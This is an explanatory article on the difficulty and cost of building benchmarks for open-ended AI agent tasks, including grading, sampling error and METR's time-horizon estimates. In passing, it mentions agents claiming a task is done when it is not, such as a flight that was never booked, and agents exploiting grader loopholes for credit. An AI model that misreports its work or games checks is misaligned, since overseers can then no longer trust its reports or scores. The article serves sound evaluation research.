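# Why evaluations for open-ended agent tasks are hard to build: expert-written benchmarks and the alternatives that scale

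## What is an agent evaluation, and what makes a task open-ended?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. It reads an instruction, takes an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result and chooses its next action, until it submits its work. An agent evaluation is a test in which evaluators give an agent a set of tasks and score what it produces. Businesses use the scores to choose between models, and developers use them to catch faults before customers do. Companies and governments also rely partly on such tests when making decisions about releasing new models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

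An agent evaluation is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, often between a few dozen and a few hundred, that people skilled in the field have written, solved and reviewed. Benchmarks work best when a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. Much of what people want from agents can't be checked this way. No program can reliably tell a good market analysis from a plausible bad one, and two competent analysts may write quite different reports. Such tasks are called "open-ended", a term that covers several difficulties.

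### The parts of an evaluation

Terms vary from group to group, but Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a fairly standard set. A task is one test item, made up of an instruction, a starting environment and a way to judge the result. The environment is the files, programs and services that the agent can read and change, usually inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that evaluators reset before every attempt. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and carries out the actions the model proposes. A run, or trial, is one attempt at a task. The grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, turns the result of a run into a score.

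For example, a web application might have a flaw that lets people log in with an empty password, and the agent's task is to repair the function responsible. To start a run, the evaluation software copies the application into a fresh sandbox and starts the harness, which sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model calls a tool to read the login code, and the harness opens the file and returns the text. The model then outputs an edit, which the harness writes to disk, and calls another tool to run the application's tests. One test fails, so the model edits the code again and reruns the tests. This time they pass, and the model stops.

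The grader then tests the application with an empty password and with no password at all, and checks that it rejects both. It also reruns the older tests to check whether the repair broke anything else. The run scores one if every test passes and zero otherwise. The agent's closing message does not affect the score. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state in which it left the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

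The same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat runs and combine the results, commonly in one of two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds in 75% of independent runs has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may care about pass@k, but a company that lets an agent talk to its customers needs to know pass^k.

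Whether an evaluation counts tasks solved at least once or tasks solved every time can change which system scores higher. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per setting, on 48 tasks adapted from two earlier benchmarks. On versions of the tasks with vague or incomplete instructions, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in 36.1% of cases and all three times in 9.7%. The NullClaw figures were 28.1% and 12.1%. The effect of a harness also depends on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the average success of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 percentage points and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. A score therefore describes a model and a harness together, and a league table that lists only models is incomplete.

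### The login repair and the memo

Suppose instead that an investment firm gives the agent a folder with a company's accounts, a sales forecast, some contracts and a few emails, and asks for a memo recommending whether to buy the company. Evaluators already use similar assignments. Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks that *RRSI* (2026) describes, supplies a folder of Word, Excel and PDF documents and requires finished files under exact names. *JobBench* (2026), which draws its tasks from professional workflows, instructs the agent to analyse any conflict between sources, explain its reasoning and justify its approach.

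The memo run starts like the login run, with a fresh copy of the folder and a model that asks to open files, but at the end somebody has to judge whether the memo is good. *FrontierFinance* (2026) gives an investment memo full marks for presentation only if, among other things, a senior partner could read it in 15 to 20 minutes and make a decision. This criterion is sensible, but no test script can apply it. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), experienced investment bankers write the grading criteria, on average 150 per task, because the score has to reflect how useful the work would be to its recipients.

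### Four properties behind the word "open-ended"

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes open-ended evaluations as having many possible correct responses, typically because the field does not divide into discrete tasks or because objective grading criteria are hard to define. This description combines features that can occur separately.

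Both the memo and the login repair have many acceptable results. The memo might recommend buying, walking away or offering less, and there might be a good case for each. A programmer could reject the empty password in the web form, in the database query or in a shared validation function. This variety doesn't make the repair hard to grade, because the tests check only what the program does. It becomes a problem when a grader compares the result with a single model answer or requires a particular route. Anthropic advises against checking for a set sequence of actions, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee.

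An open-ended task can have **unstated requirements**. Nobody tells the agent that the memo must not quote a confidential personnel file in the folder, or that a forecast from the seller deserves more suspicion than audited accounts. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when requirements are left unstated. With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%, where success means completing it without breaking any of its rules about access and permitted actions. When the researchers removed those rules from what the agent could read but kept them in the grader, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs and succeeded in none.

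That zero is partly an artefact of the design, since a person who had never heard the rules might have broken them too. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) is a fairer test because in each of its 205 scenarios, the agent can explore its surroundings and discover the constraint the user left out. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Coding tasks also have unstated requirements. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, describes behaviour that the reference solution includes but no test checks. The instruction may or may not require this behaviour.

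**No automatic check.** A requirement can be unstated and still be easy to verify. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, labels each of its 4,014 grading criteria as explicit or implicit and as objective or subjective. In the memo task, "no longer than two pages" is explicit, and a program can check it by counting pages. The requirement that the figures in a table add up to the stated total is implicit, but a program can check that too. "Make a persuasive case" is explicit, but a person has to judge it.

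Even when a task has a check, the check may not cover the whole job. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na, et al., 2026) examines a task from the software benchmark APEX-SWE that asks for a script to upload a file of users to cloud storage. Six tests confirm that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the file's rows with the original. A script that uploaded only the first row passed all six, and so did one that scrambled every email address. Of the benchmark's 25 public tasks of this type, 13 would accept a result with wrong data. Adding one line of test code fixed the problem in the upload task, but evaluators have no equivalent way to check the quality of a recommendation.

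**The task distribution is unbounded.** It is the full range of tasks people want done, each weighted by how often it arises, and any benchmark is a small sample from it. O\*NET, a US database of occupations, lists 18,796 task statements by Hua and colleagues' count, and each statement covers a great many separate assignments. Even a perfect grader would not remove this difficulty, because it lies in choosing the tasks rather than grading them. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy.

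The login repair shares most of these features with the memo. Many edits would work, some requirements are unstated, and no benchmark includes more than a small fraction of the world's software faults. The memo differs in that no program can check the part that matters most. *Work Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), uses "openness" in another sense, for how much the agent must find out on its own, such as which files are relevant and what it has permission to do. A task can be open in that sense and still end in a single number that a program can verify.

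### Validity, saturation and contamination

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. Construct validity is hard to maintain in open-ended tasks because, as NAAIMES warns, automating grading pushes evaluators towards whatever machines can easily score.

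A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close together, and so near the ceiling, that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in the model's training data, or that the agent can access them during the test. It raises scores above what the same system would achieve on fresh tasks.

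### Where tasks come from

Xu and colleagues sort the sources of tasks into four groups, which trade control against realism. Expert design offers the most control. Specialists decide what a task should demand, write it, and supply a reference answer or acceptance criteria. GAIA, a set of questions that an agent can answer only by finding information in files or on the web, was built this way. Specialists can set the difficulty and state the requirements precisely, but their tasks lose some of the conditions of real delegation, such as a vague client or a missing document.

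Other benchmarks adapt real requests. SWE-bench takes bug reports and the associated code from public repositories, and SpreadsheetBench takes questions from user forums. Their coverage is limited to what people happened to post and what the benchmark makers kept after filtering. Using public sources also risks contamination, since an agent may be able to find the original fix or reply by searching.

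A benchmark maker can also start from software and build tasks inside it. WebArena does this with working websites, OSWorld with a desktop computer and AndroidWorld with a phone. Each task begins from a prepared state, and a program inspects the state at the end, for example by checking whether a message reached the phone's database. Evaluators can repeat such a task exactly and judge the agent by what it did rather than by its own report. They can't test anything the designers left out of the environment, and they can't score anything that leaves no trace a program can read.

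The most realistic tasks reconstruct a professional's workspace, with its linked files, colleagues and finished products. TheAgentCompany simulates a firm in which some tasks cannot proceed without information from simulated co-workers. GDPval, from OpenAI, uses assignments written by experts in 44 occupations. Such tasks cost more to build and grade, and they still cover only part of the work. One GDPval task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of federal grant applicants. Hua and colleagues point out that in practice such a tool would also need formal sign-off and archiving, while the benchmark grades only the document. The login repair could come from almost any of these sources, but a convincing memo task needs experts or a reconstructed workspace, which makes it more expensive.

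### Average performance and upper bounds

People use agent scores for two purposes. A firm that wants to know whether an agent will save its staff time needs to estimate the agent's average usefulness, meaning how often it succeeds on the firm's kind of work at a price the firm would pay. A government worried about cyberattacks may want to know the most that a determined attacker could do with the agent. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that these purposes require different tests, and that only estimating the average requires a large sample of tasks.

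One number cannot measure both how reliable an agent is and whether it can succeed given many attempts. An agent that succeeds at a hard task in one run out of twenty would be close to useless as an assistant. But someone who could run it fifty times independently, and could recognise a success, would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one.

To estimate an agent's average performance, evaluators want many tasks that resemble real demand, with ordinary settings, a normal budget and no help when the agent gets stuck. A time horizon, the length of task in human working time at which an agent is estimated to succeed half the time, also measures typical success across many tasks rather than the upper bound of what the agent can do. To estimate that upper bound, evaluators want a few very hard tasks, a large budget and the best prompts they can find. NAAIMES accepts that they may need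 to adjust prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals. Kapoor and colleagues also let people clear obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out bots. They put the cost of one such trial, in which an agent built and published a phone app, at about $1,000, and that of another, in which agents wrote a compiler, at about $20,000. These trials are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, and a single success shows that an agent can do a task but not how reliably.

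Such a trial also doesn't establish a true upper bound on what an agent can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes it as widely accepted in the field that tests bound capability only from below. If the agent builds the app, it can do at least that much. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with a better prompt, a better harness or a larger budget, so the failure may reflect the limits of the evaluators' attempt rather than those of the system.

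## What does an expert-written task cost?

Most of the cost of an expert-written task is skilled people's time. Writing the instruction is relatively quick, but someone also has to assemble the files, build the software the agent will use, write a grader, attempt the task and fix whatever goes wrong. How much time this takes depends on how long the task is and how carefully the evaluators check it.

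### One task from idea to release

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks from XLANG Lab and collaborators. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It follows a PDF guide to an old reimbursement website, finds the right amount among messy receipts and traces the order through an email account and a bank account. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent must also find employee details in an earlier report, notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it before submitting. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

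Such tasks are hard to find because companies seldom publish complete workflows, which contain private data or depend on in-house software, and public tutorials mostly cover beginners' exercises. The XLANG team tried four ways of collecting ideas, including interviews, questionnaires and a language model. Interviews with practitioners produced good candidates but cost too much to repeat at scale. Questionnaires were quick to send out but yielded few usable tasks, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions about missing context. The language model generated plenty of tasks, but many had unrealistic files, unrelated steps or loopholes in the grading.

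About 90% of the final tasks came from the fourth source, a small group of annotators the team trained. The annotators learned each field from YouTube tutorials, official documentation and the software itself, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own work. So "expert-written" can mean that the writers studied a profession rather than practised it. This makes recruitment much easier, but the writers may not know which parts of the job practitioners find difficult.

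An annotator drafts the task, specifying the instruction, the input files and the expected final state, and a second annotator checks the draft for ambiguity, duplication and impossible steps. The team then builds the environment, which includes its own versions of 31 websites, such as email, banking and team chat, because live sites change their layout and block bots. The annotators fill these sites with records whose names, dates and amounts must match across every source. The expense claim also needs an email that arrives partway through and a simulated user who answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.

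The grader checks an average of 27 points in the final state of each task. A coding agent first writes tests for the scoring code. Two people then independently complete the whole task, which takes them more than three hours combined for the median task. Finally, several leading agents attempt it, and their runs reveal solutions that the task's writer did not foresee. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the points along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. The team also looks for correct results that the grader would reject, such as those with harmless formatting differences. The team sends a task back for revision after any disagreement and drops it if it remains ambiguous or infeasible.

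### Counting the hours

TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, took about 3,000 person-hours in total to build. *ShellBench* (2026) describes it as 175 tasks with weighted checkpoints, so each task took about 17 hours on average.

Review can take a large share of such a budget. For *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers, practitioners and software developers wrote 138 tasks, about seven each. For each task, they wrote the request, a description of the files the agent should deliver, the grading criteria and the evaluation script. A separate panel of four reviewed every task and accepted it only if all four agreed, which took at least 552 verdicts. Requiring unanimity makes revision common even when reviewers are lenient. If each reviewer independently objected to one draft in ten, about a third of the drafts would go back for revision.

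Experts also had to check the automated parts of the evaluation. Li and colleagues used AI judges for some of the grading, so four experts scored 50 tasks by hand for comparison. Eight experts checked the AI model that played the user. These were software and research tasks, for which AI researchers can find qualified people among their own colleagues. To build a benchmark of tax law or structural engineering tasks, they have to recruit from outside and compete with what those professions pay.

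### Timing people

Many benchmarks also need human baselines, which are timed attempts by qualified people at the same tasks. Evaluators use them to set a task's difficulty, and time horizons depend on them. METR, a research organisation, recruited software engineers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists for its first time-horizon study. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, only 286 succeeded. METR had no human baseline for 21 of the 169 tasks and relied on its researchers' estimates instead.

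In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, a METR researcher, guessed that the baselines for HCAST, METR's main task set, cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is plausible, since METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and 2,529 hours at that rate would come to about $126,000.

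Rein said in the interview, recorded in September 2025, that creating the tasks was still the most expensive and difficult part, but that baselines would start to dominate the cost at some point. Baselines take more time as tasks get longer, because a successful baseline takes as long as the task itself and every repeat takes as long again. The work of building a task depends on its environment and grader, so a task that takes ten times as long to solve need not take ten times as long to build. One contributor to METR's set spent less than 20 hours making a task that takes a person about 20 hours. Most of the effort went into meeting METR's format and into recruiting and managing a tester.

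Evaluators can save money by stopping slow attempts early, but this can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR let people drop tasks on which they were making no progress and mostly stopped attempts at eight hours. Only successful attempts counted towards a task's length, so the slowest people tended to be left out of the average. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the failed attempts included, and the estimated time horizons rose by 28–47%.

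Longer tasks also make it harder to find people. Lee calculates that one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate. He doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part. The minimum rate is probably too low for such work, since *Bounty*, an earlier public call for tasks from METR, described the engineer it had in mind as someone paid $100 to $200 an hour.

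METR has also tried to price long tasks without paying anyone to repeat them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR studied a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, through 82 successive improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Estimating the effort this way is much cheaper than paying for a human baseline, but METR stresses that the number is very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and a list of successful improvements leaves those hours out.

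### A formula for the cost

These costs fit into a simple formula:

**Cost = N × w × (B + R × L)**

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *w* the hourly wage, *B* the hours needed to build and review one task, *R* the number of paid human attempts at each task, and *L* the length of an attempt in hours. The table applies the formula to a benchmark of 50 tasks with two attempts at each, using TheAgentCompany's 17 hours for building and METR's assumed $150 an hour for everyone.

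| Task length | Building, per task | Human attempts, per task | Total for 50 tasks | Share spent on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17 hours | 2 hours | $142,500 | 11% |
| 40 hours | 17 hours | 80 hours | $727,500 | 82% |
| 160 hours | 17 hours | 320 hours | $2,527,500 | 95% |

On these assumptions, the attempts cost more than the building once a task takes longer than 8.5 hours. A constant building time of 17 hours underestimates the cost of building long tasks, which usually need more files and a more elaborate grader. If a 40-hour task took 80 hours to build, the total cost would rise to $1.2 million, and the attempts would account for half.

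Failed attempts can raise the cost further. Fifty tasks of 32 hours, with two people attempting each, require 3,200 hours of specialist time, or $480,000 at $150 an hour. But only about half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded. At that rate, getting two successful baselines per task would take about four attempts. If the failed attempts ran to full length, the baselines alone would cost $960,000, and a slightly higher wage would bring them above $1 million.

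Running the agents adds a further cost, which recurs with every new model. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents' Last Exam* that a leading agent's attempt at one of their professional tasks costs $3 to $10 on average. One run through the three difficulty tiers of their public set cost about $570 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness and about $2,400 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. Because of the expense, they repeated runs for only some of the systems they tested.

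Running five systems three times each on every task in the 50-task benchmark, at $10 a run, would cost $7,500, much less than the human labour. Runs cost far more when the agent works for days or uses a lot of computing power. At $1,000 a run, the price of the app-building trial that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the same 750 runs would cost $750,000, slightly more than creating the whole set of 40-hour tasks. METR let agents spend up to $10,000 in its study of model training.

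### Using work that is already finished

*Agents' Last Exam* is the best evidence that long professional tasks need not be this expensive. Sun and colleagues ask professionals to submit projects they have already completed, many of which took days or weeks. The finished product serves as the reference answer, so nobody has to pay for the work again. This removes most of *R* × *L* from the formula, although a contributor's recollection of how long a project took is less exact than a timed baseline.

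The team worked with more than 250 experts to collect 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law. It received 960 of them as outside submissions and commissioned the other 530. When the paper appeared in June 2026, 1,167 tasks were ready to use and 323 were still awaiting quality control.

Outsiders contributed far more here than they did to *OSWORLD 2.0*, probably because they had more help. Committees of practitioners recruit specialists in each industry. A specialist uploads a project through a website, where AI tools help refine it until it includes a description, input files, the software to use, the expected product and an evaluation method. Reviewers accept the submission or return it for revision. Engineers then turn it into a working test, try it out and send it back to the specialist if they find gaps. Finally, a committee of experts checks that the reference answer is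 correct and that the grader is neither too strict nor too lenient.

This still takes a lot of labour. Rein made the same point about existing tasks in general. They are more realistic than invented ones, but someone has to adapt them to the evaluation software. Sun and colleagues spread some of that work by deriving several tasks from one workflow. One machining workflow, for instance, supplies 18 tasks that use different workpieces but share a grading program, so the 1,490 tasks represent fewer distinct jobs. The paper also credits several hundred people as data contributors, some of whom may have taken part for the credit rather than a wage. A small team without that network would find the method hard to copy.

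The benchmark also saves on grading because programs do most of it. Depending on the task, a program compares numbers with the reference answer within a set tolerance, measures the distance between two 3D surfaces, or feeds a fixed series of inputs to a game and inspects the result. Most tasks have a minimum requirement that the agent must meet to score any points. For example, a machining plan scores zero if the cutting tool would hit something, however accurate the rest of the plan is. A minority of tasks need an AI judge, for example to assess a video clip, and the judge mostly answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

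This approach excludes much open-ended work. *Agents' Last Exam* gives "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because there is nothing objective to check. It suggests reproducing an existing game instead, so that a program can compare maps, characters and events with the original, but the task then involves copying rather than design. Reviewers also send back for redesign any task whose only proposed grading method is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. The recommendation in the investment memo would be hard to fit into this scheme. The paper shows that experts can supply long, realistic tasks in large numbers when the result can be compared with a known answer, but it gives less reason to expect the same for work that calls for judgement.

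The tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* are difficult. In the June 2026 results, the best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, fully solved 24.0% of the public tasks, and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code solved 22.0%. The same GPT-5.5 system scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. On the 38 hardest tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, no system solved more than one, and most solved none. This is partly because the team reserved this tier for the workflows that agents find hardest.

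### Outgrown before release

Making a benchmark takes months that even a well-funded team can't recover. The median task in the first version of OSWorld took a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 now scores 83.5% on the corrected edition. The median task in *OSWORLD 2.0* takes about 48 times as long. GPQA, a set of science questions, cost about $100,000 to make. It was extremely hard for models in early 2024, but the best of them had nearly saturated it little more than a year later.

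Lee estimates that the length of task agents can handle has recently doubled every six or seven months. If that continues, it will grow three- to fourfold in a year. If a team spent a year making tasks three times as long as today's agents can manage, new agents would already succeed about half the time when the benchmark was published. To stay ahead, the team has to aim for much longer tasks, which take longer to make.

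Hiring more people only partly solves this problem, because they can work on many tasks at once but can't speed up a single baseline. A 160-hour attempt takes one person four weeks full-time. If that person discovers near the end that a file is missing or that the grader rejects a valid answer, the team has to repair the task and find someone else to start over, which takes at least another four weeks. At the pace Lee describes, the length of task that agents can handle would grow by about a fifth in those eight weeks.

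## How much can a few hundred tasks tell us?

Agent benchmarks are small because tasks are expensive, and a different selection of tasks could easily have changed an agent's score by several points. This sampling error is modest for a benchmark's overall average but very large for the score on its few hardest tasks, which usually matter most for judging new models.

### The error in a score

Suppose an agent attempts each task once, scoring one for success and zero for failure, and would succeed on a randomly chosen task with probability *p*. A success lies 1 − *p* above the average and a failure lies *p* below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *N* independent tasks divides the variance by *N*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

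**SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)**

METR's current set has 228 tasks. If an agent succeeds on 80% of them, the standard error is √(0.16/228), or 2.6 percentage points. A score falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so a score of 80% is consistent with true rates from about 75% to 85%. Evaluators would need four times as many tasks to halve the error.

The formula assumes that every task is independent evidence, but benchmark makers often derive several tasks from one idea, like the 18 machining tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*. An agent that solves one of them will probably solve the others. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families, an average of 2.85 tasks each. If we assume, without measuring it,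 that ρ is 0.5, the variance nearly doubles and the standard error rises to 3.7 points. The 228 tasks are then as informative as about 118 independent ones. The actual loss of information is probably larger for a given ρ, because the families range from one task to 20 and the big ones add a lot of repetition.

Running each task several times reduces the error in a benchmark score only modestly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, two-thirds of the variance in its score comes from the choice of tasks and one-third from luck during the runs. Six runs per task, METR's usual number, would then reduce the standard error by 15%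 compared with a single run. An unlimited number would reduce it by 18%, so evaluators need more tasks to reduce it further.

### Four out of five

Suppose a benchmark has only five very long tasks and an agent solves four. The score is again 80%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to just over 99%. An agent with a true rate of 28% would solve at least four of the five about once in 40 tries, and an agent with a true rate of 99.5% would fail at least one about as rarely. Even a perfect five out of five is consistent with a true rate as low as 48%.

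Measuring an 80% success rate to within ten points either way takes about 60 independent tasks. The cost formula above implies roughly $50,000 per 160-hour task, so 60 of them would cost about $3 million.

High reliability is even harder to measure. Writing for METR (2026), a researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 independent tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence of a rate of at least 99%. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

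### How METR turns scores into hours

METR's time horizon is the best-known statistic built on a benchmark of this size. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that METR's plot of horizons against release dates helped to build support for slowing AI development. For each agent, METR fits this curve:

**P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))**

Here *t* is a task's length, measured as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is σ(0) = 1/2. The horizon for any success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

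With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is only about an hour and ten minutes, so an agent with a "12-hour horizon" may fail one in five tasks that take a person that long. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster.

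METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family. To find the 95% interval, it randomly samples families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, allowing repeats at each stage. It does this many times, fits the curve to each sample, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the set.

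METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from HCAST and five machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. The tasks range in length from about a second to 30 hours. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it has measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more.

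### Wider intervals for stronger models

The intervals have grown much wider as models have approached the end of the set. The first three rows of the table come from METR's January release, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 2.7 |
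| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |

The first three rows predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but the correction doesn't explain the jump in the last column. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to one half, evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than that. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR therefore had few clear failures for locating the upper end of the curve. If a random sample leaves out some of those failures, the fitted horizon can be far longer than the longest task in the set.

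Adding more long tasks reduces the uncertainty. With the older set, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and the January additions reduced that to 2.3 times. But models improved faster than METR could add tasks. When METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set, which has only five tasks longer than that.

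*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme example of the same problem. It estimates the model's time horizon when the model must answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. The model solved nearly everything on ten of the benchmarks, and the estimate was 150 minutes. The paper then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes without any new test of the model.

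Short tasks can also affect the horizon of a strong model. In a research note published in March 2026, METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changes only improved the model's results. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the best-fitting curve much flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which raises the 50% horizon, but it also lowers the 80% horizon.

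A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. In the same note, excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the RE-Bench problems. The model solved four of them in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the note's author suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon. Both estimates are defensible, even though the first is about a day and a half of work and the second is just under a day.

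### The level and the trend

Reanalyses of METR's data in October and November 2026 mostly agree that the growth rate is much better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis raised the horizons by counting failed human attempts, also allowed for uncertainty in task lengths, which widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

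The growth rate is more stable because horizons grow exponentially. If METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that affects only long tasks would change the doubling time, but only slightly over the whole period. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 100,000, or nearly 17 doublings, and overestimating the longest tasks by a factor of two would account for only one of them.

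This argument is much weaker for recent growth. At one doubling every four months, a year contains only three doublings. If one of those came from overestimated task lengths, the true doubling time would be six months. The METR author concedes a colleague's point that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no human baselines. ErnestScribbler points out a related bias that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth rate would be wrong too.

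The length estimates are noisy. METR's note finds that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because some tasks rank among the longest only through error. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by roughly 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizon, but METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. Both corrections are plausible, but their sizes can't be determined from the data.

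Nguyen and Fithian examined whether human time is a good measure of difficulty. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the logistic one on all 12 measures.

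They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into hours, the points lay almost exactly where METR had put its horizons. This suggests that METR's method tracks general ability on these tasks well, even where its conversion into human time is off. They found that repeated runs of one model on one task gave the same result every time in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% with independent runs and METR-style curves, so much of the data from repeated runs is redundant.

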